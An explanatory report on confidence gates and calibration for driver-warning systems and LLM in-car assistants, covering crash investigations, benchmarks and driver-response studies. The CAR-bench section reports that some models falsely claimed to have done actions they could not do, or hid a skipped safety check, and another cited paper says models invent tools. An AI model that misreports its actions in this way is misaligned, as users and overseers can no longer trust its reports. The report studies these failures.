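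The method then adjusts the result for the detector's overall error rates. On the night-time videos, this adjustment capped the confidence at 59%, so a 60% threshold would have blocked every microsleep warning. In frames with a confidence between 53% and 57%, the label was right about 80% of the time. The researchers did not expect these confidence levels to be calibrated, and their test confirmed that they weren't.

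### Updating a probability frame by frame

Recursive Bayesian filtering replaces the count with a probability that the system updates at every frame. Kılınç and colleagues use it for lane changes, and for an eye camera the formula is:

P(state now | all frames) = (1/Z) × P(this frame | state now) × Σ P(state now | previous state) × P(previous state | earlier frames)

The system predicts the current state by summing over the possible previous states, "open" and "closed". The prediction uses the last estimate and how often eyes open or close between frames. The system then multiplies the prediction for each state by the likelihood, which is the probability of the current frame given that state. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

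Suppose, with invented figures, that closed eyes stay closed from one frame to the next 90% of the time and open eyes close 2% of the time. The network outputs "closed" for 90% of closed eyes and 5% of open ones. The initial probability of closed eyes is 0.05, so the prediction for the first frame is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.064. If the network then outputs "closed", the probability becomes

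(0.90 × 0.064) / (0.90 × 0.064 + 0.05 × 0.936) = 0.55

Two more "closed" outputs complete the example:

| Frame | Predicted probability of closed eyes | After the output "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

If the third output had been "open", the probability would have fallen to 0.38 instead of returning to its starting value. If the third frame had been missing, the system could have used the prediction of 0.85. The filter can handle misread and missing frames, which a consecutive count can't do.

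However, it estimates only whether the eyes are closed now. Eyes also close during a blink, so a drowsiness warning still needs a rule about how long they stay closed.

The formula takes a likelihood, but the network outputs a probability, so developers must also convert the network's score before using it. Kılınç and colleagues do this by dividing the probability of each state by that state's share of the training data. If 5% of the training frames showed closed eyes, a score of 0.9 for "closed" becomes 0.9/0.05, and the remaining 0.1 for "open" becomes 0.1/0.95, a ratio of about 171 to 1. Without the division, the ratio would be 9 to 1, and the filter would count the rarity of closed eyes again in every frame.

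The formula assumes that each frame is independent evidence once the state is known, which Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true for their data. The assumption fails badly for glare. In the example, two frames of glare that the network misclassifies as "closed" would raise the probability to 0.95, and further frames would raise it more. A designer could add a third state for "camera blinded", but the system would then need a way to recognise it, such as a measure of reflections on the lenses.

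### Blocking a response at high speed

Developers can also suppress a response altogether where they expect too many false alarms. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains that Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control to ignore stationary objects, including vehicles, at approach speeds of 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because it may detect them falsely at long distances. The NTSB gives the limit as 65 mph. It adds that "stationary" means the sensors have never seen the object move, so the rule covers a queue of traffic that had already stopped when it came into view.

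Ford is concerned that the sensors may mistake a sign, overpass or bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and that the car would then brake for no reason in fast traffic. But the rule applies regardless of confidence, which amounts to a threshold of 1. If the probability of a stopped vehicle were truly 99%, ignoring it would make sense only if a false response were at least 99 times as bad as a miss.

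A better defence is that the confidence scores are unreliable at that range. The rule would then serve as a rough check on reliability, using speed and object type instead of a measured score. Its weakness is that it falls back on giving the driver no warning. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system but does not specifically mention the speed limit on braking for stationary vehicles.

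Many drivers evidently expected the car to brake. NHTSA reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports involving BlueCruise and related Ford systems and found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had failed to respond to stopped or slow-moving vehicles. Drivers often said that they had to brake hard or that the car's emergency braking activated.

Both 2024 crashes happened at night, with the Fords travelling at over 70 mph towards stationary vehicles. The crashes killed three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. The suppression rule explains why the cruise control didn't slow down, but forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking are separate functions that aren't subject to the rule's speed limit. Emergency braking requires high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary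 vehicle in such conditions.

The Philadelphia car's recorded data show that its combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but the system's confidence that the stopped car was a threat was too low for braking. Within the last 0.2 seconds, the software requested a collision warning, which needed less confidence. The NTSB could not establish whether the driver received the warning.

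A lower threshold would have helped little at that point. The car was travelling at 72 mph and was 13 metres away, so even immediate full braking would have slowed it by only about 8 mph. The system needed to detect the vehicle much earlier. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded the detections and their confidence saved no data from the crash.

The NTSB also found that both drivers had enough opportunity to see the hazard. It attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to distraction and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol and distraction, with overreliance on BlueCruise in both. It named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing cause in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, the contributing causes were the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and a design that allowed it.

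NHTSA opened its investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* asked Ford to justify every design choice that restricts braking by speed or type of hazard, and to include the speed thresholds and the alternatives it had considered. The investigation appears to be still open, as the Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes it as continuing and there are no reports of a recall or a closing decision. Ford told the newspaper that its system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention.

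NHTSA has also examined the opposite error, false braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator ended that investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This weakens the case for treating false braking as an extreme danger. Ford may still need its rule, though, because a car that responded to every doubtful stationary object might brake far more often than those Teslas did.

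### The one-second delay in Tempe

In an earlier crash, the system delayed both braking and the alert. On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over if needed, so the timing of the alert mattered, as it does in driver assistance.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on that crash, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its label for her several times, between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, much as a single open-eye frame resets the microsleep count. It therefore failed to anticipate that she would walk in front of the car.

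The software detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second, during which the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from the woman. The operator, who had been distracted by a phone during the drive, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision.

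## Confidence gates for advice from language models

A drowsiness monitor can wait for more camera frames before it warns the driver, but a voice assistant usually answers a question only once, so its confidence gate has to work from a single reply. The monitor also chooses from a short list of outputs, such as "eyes open" and "eyes closed", while the assistant can word a correct reply in many ways. Someone has to decide which replies count as correct before anyone can measure calibration.

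One reply can also mix claims of different reliability. Suppose a driver asks about a warning light, and the assistant answers that the light means low tyre pressure, that the correct pressure is 2.5 bar and that the car can safely go another 80 km. If the probabilities that these claims are right are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, their average is 0.86, so the reply passes a gate that requires an average of 0.8. But if the errors are independent, the probability that the whole reply is right is only 0.62. The claim about driving another 80 km is the least reliable and the most dangerous to get wrong. A safer gate would score each claim separately and remove or qualify the weak ones.

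Drivers can't tell right answers from wrong ones by how they sound, because language models phrase both equally fluently. *CarExpert* (2023), a paper on in-car question answering, includes an exchange in which the question is how to exit the car while driving on the highway and the answer is to press the button.

A reply can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out, and a gate that scores only the claims in the reply would miss the omission. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest to stress-test a car-manual assistant supplied by BMW and see how reliably it passes on safety information when a driver needs it.

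### Four confidence signals

**Token probabilities.** Language models generate text in tokens (words or parts of words) and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which is different from the probability that the reply is true. A 20-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of only 0.36, even if all the alternative tokens were synonyms. Developers can avoid this problem by giving the model a multiple-choice question, such as whether the driver should continue, stop soon or stop now, and reading the probability of the letter for each option.

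Reading token probabilities takes almost no time, but many commercial models don't provide them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of robots rather than cars, could use them in only one of six model configurations, so it offers little evidence on their calibration. It cites earlier research in which confidence estimates based on repeated answers were better calibrated than token probabilities when a question was ambiguous.

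**Stated confidence.** The model can also write its confidence as a number, which adds a few tokens or one short call. But this number is generated text and may not match how often the model is right. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) prompted a general-purpose model to decide whether a person in a conversation needed a hint and to give its confidence from 0 to 100. The scores ranked a moment that needed a hint above one that did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

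**Agreement among repeated answers.** The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the answers match. If eight out of ten answers give a pressure of 2.5 bar, the score is 0.8. For longer replies, the system first has to group answers that mean the same thing.

The main drawback is time. In *CAR-bench*, a set of tests for in-car assistants, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) measured two models from 2025, at about 1.1 seconds per call for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.7 seconds for GPT-5. Ten calls in sequence would take 11 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and almost four minutes with GPT-5. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but still uses ten times as much computing as a single call.

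A separate verifier model can compare the reply with the car's manual and estimate the probability that the manual supports it. The delay depends on the verifier's size and hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), which is self-published, gives rough figures of 10 to 70 milliseconds for small decision models and 0.5 to 5 seconds for language models. One version of Talukder and Haque's small gate took 1.8 seconds per decision on a four-core cloud processor. A car at 100 km/h travels 50 metres in that time. The vision-language model in Qiu and colleagues' driver monitor was even slower.

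There is little evidence on how well such verifiers are calibrated. The closest comparison is Talukder and Haque's classifiers, which had ECEs from 0.04 to 0.30, but these predict whether a hint is needed rather than whether it is right. A verifier can also repeat the first model's mistake if both rely on the same outdated manual.

Derner compares these signals most directly, fitting and cross-validating each one on 432 labelled household instructions. The scores below are averages over the six model configurations, and lower is better. The graded scores are the model's own ratings, from 0 to 1, of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky an instruction is.

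| Signal | Model calls | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 1 | 0.389 | 0.190 |
| Vote among ten answers | 10 | 0.402 | 0.189 |
| Stated probabilities and graded scores | 2 | 0.328 | 0.169 |
| Vote and graded scores | 11 | 0.309 | 0.165 |

After recalibration, one set of stated probabilities was about as good as a vote among ten answers. Adding the graded scores to them brought most of the improvement with only two calls, so this combination is more plausible for a driver waiting for an answer.

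### Answer, ask, hedge or decline

A low confidence score is a reason not to give the normal answer, but the best alternative depends on why the model is uncertain. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) separates three causes: an ambiguous question, missing documents and a model that isn't capable enough. The assistant can ask the driver to clarify an ambiguous question, search for missing documents, or pass a question that is too hard to a better model. If neither a search nor a better model is available, the assistant should decline to answer.

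Chow's rule applies to the choice between answering and asking. Suppose a driver asks for directions to "the station" in a town that has two, and going to the wrong one is 20 times as bad as having to answer a question. If the driver's reply would settle which station they meant, the assistant should choose one without asking only if its confidence is above 0.95. On a busy roundabout, having to answer a question might be five times as bad as usual, which would lower the threshold to 0.75. If the car has no tyre-pressure sensor, asking the driver to rephrase a question about tyre pressure does not help at any level of confidence.

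Existing tests differ on how readily an assistant should ask questions. One criterion in *LoCar* (2026) is that an in-vehicle assistant should confirm with the user whenever required information is missing, rather than act on an inferred intention. Kirmayr and colleagues instruct the assistant to look for the answer in the car's own data first, such as a stored preference for the fastest route, and they count an unnecessary question as a failure. Their rule suits drivers better because every question takes some attention away from the road, but it depends on the stored preference still being right.

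Hedging means giving the answer with a qualification, such as "This is probably the tyre-pressure light, but check the manual when you stop." It is useful if the driver can check the claim or can act on it safely even if it is wrong. If the model hedges every reply, the driver cannot tell reliable answers from doubtful ones.

Declining to answer prevents the assistant from giving false information, but it can leave the driver in danger. If the driver asks whether to continue with a red oil-pressure light on and the assistant only replies that it can't answer, the driver may keep going. A better fallback is to advise stopping as soon as it is safe, which doesn't require identifying the cause.

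### CATWAY's calibrated decisions for robots

Derner's study, from November 2026, works out such a choice in full for robots that receive written instructions. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it. CATWAY, the gate that Derner proposes, estimates the probability of each condition and chooses the response with the lowest expected penalty:

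| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that the robot should execute the instruction only if

p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(infeasible) + 18 p(unsafe)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, in the same order. The right-hand side is 0.80, so the robot executes the instruction. If two percentage points move from "clear" to "unsafe", the right-hand side rises to 1.16, and the robot asks instead.

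The probabilities have to come from one of the confidence signals, and Derner shows why a vote alone is a poor choice. The ten answers were unanimous for 74 to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model configuration. Ten matching answers don't justify a probability of 1, so the vote-only gate adds a small constant v to the count for each condition:

p(condition) = (votes + v) / (10 + 4v)

If all ten votes are for "clear", the gate executes the instruction when 10 + v > 25v, or when v is below 5/12 (about 0.417). Every unanimous "clear" vote produces the same probabilities, so the gate executes either all of these instructions or none.

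Derner fitted v on household instructions. For the open-weight model Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, the fitted value was 0.447, so the gate triggered a question for every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote. This caution was defensible on new household instructions, where 38 of the 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong, although Derner notes that some of the labels may be debatable. In two new settings, a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot, all 42 such votes were right, so every question was unnecessary. With v one step lower on the grid of values Derner searched, the gate would have let all 42 instructions run.

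A unanimous vote can therefore show that the model's answer is stable, but not how often stable answers are right. They were right 81% of the time in the household test and 100% in the new settings, so developers need labelled cases from the setting where they will use the system. A good result on a small sample still isn't conclusive, because even 42 correct votes out of 42 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

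CATWAY combines the vote with the graded scores, so unanimous votes no longer all get the same response. On the household test, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.83 when the model chose a response directly and 0.57 when the prompt also stated the penalties. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household test and the two new settings, though several simpler gates also executed none. But it was more cautious with harmless instructions, executing 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

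CATWAY's advantage was smaller in the new settings and on an external set of smart-home instructions. There, a prompt that stated the penalties did not differ significantly from CATWAY for four of the six model configurations, and it needed one call instead of eleven. Derner also defined the candidate gates and the rule for choosing among them after seeing test results, which may make the chosen gate look better than it is. All the decisions were made on text, and no robot carried them out. A car would need its own penalties, because a question that only delays a robot can distract a driver.

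### When to offer a hint

An assistant that speaks without being asked needs another gate to decide whether this is a good moment to speak. Talukder and Haque studied this in October 2026 for a wearable assistant that listens to conversations and offers hints of one to three words, such as a name the wearer is trying to remember. Their data are semi-synthetic conversation transcripts, not recordings from cars. The test set has 28,058 pauses, and a hint was needed at about 12% of them.

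The researchers found the threshold at which each of six gate models would give a false alarm at 2% of the pauses that needed no hint:

| Gate model | Threshold | Needed hints detected | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 77% | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 74% | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 70% | 0.081 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 69% | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 66% | 0.043 |
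| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 55% | 0.076 |

The highest threshold is more than three times the lowest. In the worst case, Gemma-3-270M lost 28 points of F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) when the researchers ran it at another model's threshold. Its own threshold was the lowest of the six, so the higher one must have made it miss many more hints. A developer who replaces the model in a car's assistant and keeps the old threshold could make the assistant almost silent without noticing.

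The table also shows that a model can rank pauses well and still be poorly calibrated. RoBERTa-large detected more of the needed hints within the false-alarm budget than any other model, but had by far the highest ECE. As with warnings, poor calibration matters only if developers calculate the threshold from the relative harms of false alarms and missed hints. Even after recalibration, the six models would need different thresholds for a 2% budget, because they differ in how well they separate the two kinds of pause.

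Choosing the right moment also doesn't guarantee a good hint. With the Llama gate at its ordinary setting and a model of the same size writing the hints, 76% of the hints came at moments that needed one, but only 24% also matched the reference hint exactly. Exact matching rejects synonyms, so the true share of useful hints is higher. A stricter gate with a 1% false-alarm limit raised the exact-match share from 24% to 30%, but the system then delivered an exact match at only 21% of the moments that needed a hint, down from 26%.

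### In-car assistants without the right tool

The most relevant evidence from the automotive field is CAR-bench, which Kirmayr and colleagues developed at BMW and Augsburg University. It tests assistants that control a simulated car through 58 software tools, for jobs such as finding routes, checking the weather and opening the sunroof. In 90 of the tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or the information it should return, so that the assistant could not fulfil the request. The assistant passes if it acknowledges the limitation instead of inventing a result. Another 50 tasks contain an ambiguity that the assistant has to resolve by checking the car's data or asking the user.

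The researchers ran each task three times. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Missing tool or data: passed at least once | Passed all three times | Ambiguous request: passed at least once | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 60% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 48% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 46% | 62% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 31% | 46% | 22% |

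CAR-bench tests the assistants without a confidence gate, but its results suggest how much checking for agreement among repeated answers could help. In 22% of the tasks with something missing, GPT-5 passed on some runs and failed on others, so repeating the request might reveal the problem. In another 18% it failed every time, so repeated answers could agree on the same error. Some of these failures came from the language model that played the driver. In a separate check of five runs per task, that model's mistakes were the only cause of failure in 8 of the 90 tasks.

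Whether a gate catches a failure also depends on the kind of failure. GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 more often concealed that it had skipped a secondary step, such as the weather check that the rules require before opening the sunroof. If the assistant skips that check and truthfully reports that the sunroof is open, every claim in its reply may be correct, and a gate that scores those claims would let the reply through.

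Ordinary software can catch many of these failures without a confidence score, because the car has a list of its tools and a record of which actions failed. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes a system that stops the model's program when it would use a value marked "unknown" and makes the model acknowledge that the information is missing. The system also tracks failed actions so that the assistant can't report them as successful. On CAR-bench, it performed best on tasks with something missing. Such checks can't establish whether a passage from the manual answers the driver's question, so advice still needs a confidence score or a verifier.

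The evidence is mixed on whether better reasoning solves the problem. Models that reason before answering did better on CAR-bench, but *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that strengthening a model's reasoning makes it more likely to invent tools. Its tests include requests for which the model has no tool or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

Newer systems have improved on the original CAR-bench scores. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 written instructions that another model revised after comparing successful and failed attempts. The share of tasks it passed all three times, averaged over the task types, rose from 59.9% to 94.5%, but the researchers had used the same tasks to develop the instructions. On a hidden set of tasks, the method with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol consistently completed about 70%, the best result in the competition,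 compared with about 50% for the baseline.

The simulated drivers in these tests exchange text messages with the assistant and never have to watch the road. No field data on gated in-car advice have been found, so it is unknown how often such gates stop wrong advice in real traffic or withhold advice that a driver needed.

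## How drivers respond to false alarms, misses and displayed uncertainty

The benefit of a warning system depends on what drivers do when a warning sounds and how they drive while the system is silent. Researchers call these compliance and reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act as long as there is no alert. A driver complies by braking at a collision chime, and relies on the system by reading a text message because the collision warning is silent.

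In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance, the driver's willingness to act on a warning, because compliance should depend on precision. Misses should weaken reliance, the willingness to trust silence, which should depend on how often silence is right. Raising a threshold should therefore increase compliance and reduce reliance.

Experiments only partly support this separation. In two experiments with simulated drones, compliance and reliance were relatively independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In their 2007 version, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Another laboratory study found that false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance, but each also had a smaller effect on the other response.

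Drivers also have much less chance to learn about misses than about false alarms. In the earlier eye-camera example, 10 of the 9,712 silences (0.1%) were misses. If the camera missed 50 of the 100 eye closures instead of 10, the share would still be only 0.5%. A driver could hardly notice the difference, and a driver who has just had a microsleep may not know it happened.

### False alarms that drivers can understand

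Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether drivers respond differently when they can see why a warning sounded. They distinguished false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which have a visible cause that the driver doesn't consider dangerous. Both count as false alarms in the usual two-by-two table.

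The researchers recruited 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 for a 27-minute simulator drive through an urban area at 35 mph (56 km/h). Each driver encountered 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parking car straightening its position. Four were similar but required the driver to brake or steer, for example because the parking car pulled out. In the last event, a parked car suddenly entered the road.

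A quarter of the drivers had no warning system. Another quarter had an accurate one, which sounded only for the five real hazards. The other two systems also sounded for those five but added 12 unwarranted alarms. One gave these for the 12 harmless events, and the other gave them 100 metres before or after, where the driver could see no reason for them. Both systems therefore had a precision of 29%, but drivers treated them very differently:

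| System | Alarms | Precision | Drivers braked at unwarranted alarms | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 100% | – | 3.3 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 17 | 29% | 82% of the time | 3.8 |
| Random false alarms | 17 | 29% | 35% of the time | 2.5 |

Part of the difference in braking comes from the events, since drivers who received no warning also braked for some of them. But drivers who received unnecessary alarms braked at these harmless events more often than any other group.

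The effect carried over to the four slower hazards, for which all three systems gave the same warning. Drivers accustomed to unnecessary alarms braked more often than every other group. Drivers accustomed to random alarms slowed down less than those with either of the other systems, and they steered around the hazard more often. Lees and Lee conclude that these drivers tended not to comply with the warnings, responded late and then had to swerve.

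The benefit of a warning also depended on distraction. Half of the drivers in each group had to search a list of phrases on a touchscreen, a task that drew about 25 glances a minute. These distracted drivers released the accelerator faster with any of the three systems, even the one with random alarms, than with no system. Among undistracted drivers, those with the accurate system reacted more slowly than those with none.

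For the final, sudden hazard, neither the type of warning nor distraction had a significant effect. Each driver met it only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Collisions were too rare to compare.

The unwarranted alarms were also far more frequent than in real traffic. Twelve alarms in about 16 miles is a rate of 76 per 100 miles. A field test that Lees and Lee cite, with 66 drivers and 49,000 miles, recorded 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. A 27-minute drive can't show whether unnecessary alarms would still build trust after months of daily use, and Lees and Lee expect frequent ones to annoy drivers.

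Even so, the experiment is a good reason to penalize some false alarms less than others. If a miss has a penalty of 50 and a random false alarm has a penalty of 1, the threshold is about 0.02. If a false alarm with an obvious cause has a penalty of only 0.2, its threshold falls to 0.004. A collision warning could then sound earlier for a visible car edging out of a parking space than for an unexplained radar echo. The results also support Nadler and colleagues' decision to count a pedestrian warning as correct even if the driver has already seen the pedestrian.

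### When a reliable system makes drivers careless

A more reliable warning system doesn't always make drivers safer. For *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, Maltz and Shinar gave 43 people in a simulator an imperfect collision warning and a second task that required looking and thinking. Distracted drivers responded to the less reliable system's alarms by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead. Drivers relied too much on the more reliable versions.

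Lees and Lee found no comparable effect on how drivers divided their attention. Drivers with a warning system didn't complete significantly more searches on the touchscreen than drivers without one. But only eight distracted drivers used each system, and they had less than half an hour to get used to it.

Over-reliance matters most when a system rarely fails, because the driver gets little practice at noticing its failures. Suppose a driver without a warning system overlooks 2% of hazards. With a system that detects 90% of hazards, the driver would miss 0.2% if they stayed as attentive as before and always responded to warnings. If the absence of warnings made them careless enough to overlook 20% of hazards on their own, they would again miss 2% with the system, which would then have no net benefit. This calculation assumes that driver and system fail independently. In fog or glare they may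 well fail together, and the driver would then miss more hazards.

### Switching the system off

A driver who loses patience with a system can also switch it off, which turns every later hazard into a miss. In a 2021 online survey of 1,822 Swedish drivers, Klingegård and Larsson, in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, asked which assistance systems people had and whether they used them:

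| System | Drivers who have it | Share of them who don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping assist | 636 | 28% |
| Lane-departure warning | 997 | 24% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1,113 | 10% |
| Blind-spot detection | 718 | 5% |
| Collision warning or emergency braking for cars | 1,214 | 4% |
| The same for pedestrians and cyclists | 868 | 3% |

Drivers were about six times as likely to leave lane-departure warning unused as collision warning or emergency braking. This may be because lane warnings are more frequent and often occur when the car touches the line harmlessly. Klingegård and Larsson don't test this explanation, because they analyse the detailed answers only for adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assist. The manufacturer's default settings may also contribute.

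Among the 461 people who used lane-keeping assist, 48% had wanted to use it but had to turn it off because of bad weather, and 45% because of glare. About 45% said they at least sometimes turned it off because it made driving less pleasant. Klingegård and Larsson recruited respondents through a Facebook advertisement, and more than 80% of the users they analysed were men, so the percentages may not hold for drivers in general.

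The best threshold depends partly on how many drivers turn the system off. Suppose a sensitive setting detects 95% of hazards, but 24% of drivers turn the system off. Across all drivers, it detects 72% of hazards. If a stricter setting detects 85% and only 5% of drivers turn the system off, it detects 81% across all drivers. Developers who compare the two settings only on recorded drives would choose the sensitive one, because that comparison leaves out the drivers who would turn the system off.

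### The Hyundai complaint

In *Ledezma v. Hyundai Motor America*, a 2026 class action in California, drivers say that their cars wrongly warn them that they are distracted. The system, Forward Attention Warning, uses an infrared camera on the steering column to monitor the driver's eyes, face and head position. The case covers certain Santa Fe, Ioniq 5, Tucson, Santa Cruz and Palisade models from 2024 to 2026.

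The plaintiffs allege that the system gives repeated warnings to drivers who are looking straight at the road. They blame sunglasses, prescription glasses, hats, slight head movements, the driver's height, hand positions on the wheel, squinting and sun glare. They also allege that, when cruise control is on, a false detection can disable it and trigger emergency braking that stops the car. According to the complaint, Hyundai knew about the false warnings and advised drivers to change their glasses, adjust their seats and look at the road.

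Hyundai's owner's manuals list many of these conditions as limitations. They warn that the system may not work properly, or may operate unexpectedly, if the driver wears sunglasses or thick glasses, is too tall or too short, narrows their eyes while laughing or in bright sun, or blocks the camera with a hand on the wheel. They also list heavy eye make-up, masks, reflections and a picture of a face as causes.

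The overlap doesn't prove the allegations. If they are true, a persistence rule would do little to prevent the warnings, because most of these conditions last for minutes or for the whole drive. A reliability gate would be more useful, because it could detect an obscured or unusual face and report that monitoring was unavailable instead of classifying the driver as distracted.

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate among a small group of drivers. If 2% of drivers get six false alarms an hour on every trip and the rest get none, the average is 0.12 an hour, or about one every eight hours, which sounds tolerable. A distraction warning is also inexplicable to a driver who is watching the road, and inexplicable alarms reduced trust in the experiment by Lees and Lee.

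### TriDrive's calibration and its drivers

In *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) measured both the calibration of their warning model, TriDrive, and drivers' opinions of its warnings. TriDrive judges the driver's behaviour in the context of the traffic. A glance at a phone may be harmless at a red light but dangerous once the light turns green or the car creeps towards the one in front.

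TriDrive has two parts. A forecasting model predicts how the driver, vehicle and surrounding traffic will move over the next five seconds. A much smaller model, the warning probe, decides whether to warn the driver. The probe is a set of decision trees that uses 77 measurements, including the driver's posture and face, the vehicle's speed, and the distance to the car ahead. The researchers trained it on 979 moments of recorded driving that people had labelled, 182 of which warranted a warning.

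The warning decision doesn't use the forecasts because they didn't consistently improve it. Even when the researchers gave a version of the probe the true future instead of a forecast, it ranked moments hardly any better.

The comparison model was a learned imitation of openpilot's attention alerts. On 512 labelled moments, 63 of which warranted a warning, the results were:

| | ECE | Brier score |
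|---|---|---|
| TriDrive's warning probe | 0.028 | 0.103 |
| Imitation of openpilot's alerts | 0.408 | 0.273 |
| The same score for every moment (0.123) | 0 | 0.108 |

By ECE, the probe looks about 15 times better than the imitation. By Brier score, it is only about 5% better than a constant that tells the driver nothing. The constant has an ECE of zero because it equals the share of these moments that warranted a warning. (Developers couldn't know that share exactly in advance, so the constant is a yardstick and not a usable model.)

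The probe does provide some information. On a nearly identical set of 509 moments, it gave a moment that warranted a warning a higher score than one that didn't 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the imitation. The advantage came from manual driving, where the figures were 73% and 56%. With driving assistance on, the imitation did better, at 75% against 66%, though only 32 moments in that group warranted a warning.

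The imitation model had learned to predict when openpilot would give an alert, while the test labels recorded whether people thought a warning was justified. Platt scaling, a simple recalibration, corrected most of the model's poor calibration and reduced the probe's advantage over it in Brier score from 0.170 to 0.016.

The researchers then tested TriDrive on the road with 14 people, who drove the same route in their own cars with TriDrive and with openpilot's actual driver monitor. The two devices looked identical, the drivers didn't know which was which, and the order alternated. Afterwards, the drivers rated the warnings on seven-point scales. On average, they rated TriDrive's as:

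- more appropriate, by 1.79 points
- more timely, by 2.67 points
- more annoying, by 1.17 points.

The last two figures come from the 12 drivers who rated both systems on that question. Overall, seven drivers preferred TriDrive, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference. With so few drivers, that result is inconclusive.

Annoyance may explain why four drivers preferred openpilot despite TriDrive's better-timed warnings. None of the four rated openpilot's warnings as more appropriate or more timely than TriDrive's. One gave TriDrive 7 out of 7 for timing and openpilot 1, but also gave TriDrive 6 for annoyance. TriDrive's average annoyance score was 4.5 among these four and 2.7 among the seven drivers who preferred it.

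Drivers commented on frequent warnings and loud sounds, and some were unsure why a warning had sounded. Others praised quick warnings about crossing pedestrians and stopping vehicles. Many of the annoying warnings may therefore have resembled the unnecessary alarms in the simulator, whose cause the driver could see but didn't need to be warned about. In a separate test on recorded manual driving, at one of the probe's settings, only about 29% of its alerts were warranted and it gave an estimated 8.6 false alarms an hour. Both figures are very uncertain.

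The road test compares different functions as well as different models. TriDrive responds to traffic, while openpilot's monitor responds to driver inattention. Some drivers may have rated openpilot's timing low because it rarely warned them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge lacking a complete comparison of how many warnings each driver received. An experimenter sat in the passenger seat throughout, and the study didn't measure crashes or vehicle control.

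These ratings also can't show that drivers appreciate good calibration, because the drivers never saw a score and didn't try the badly calibrated imitation. Drivers notice the operating point, the timing and the sound, and recalibration alone needn't change any of these.

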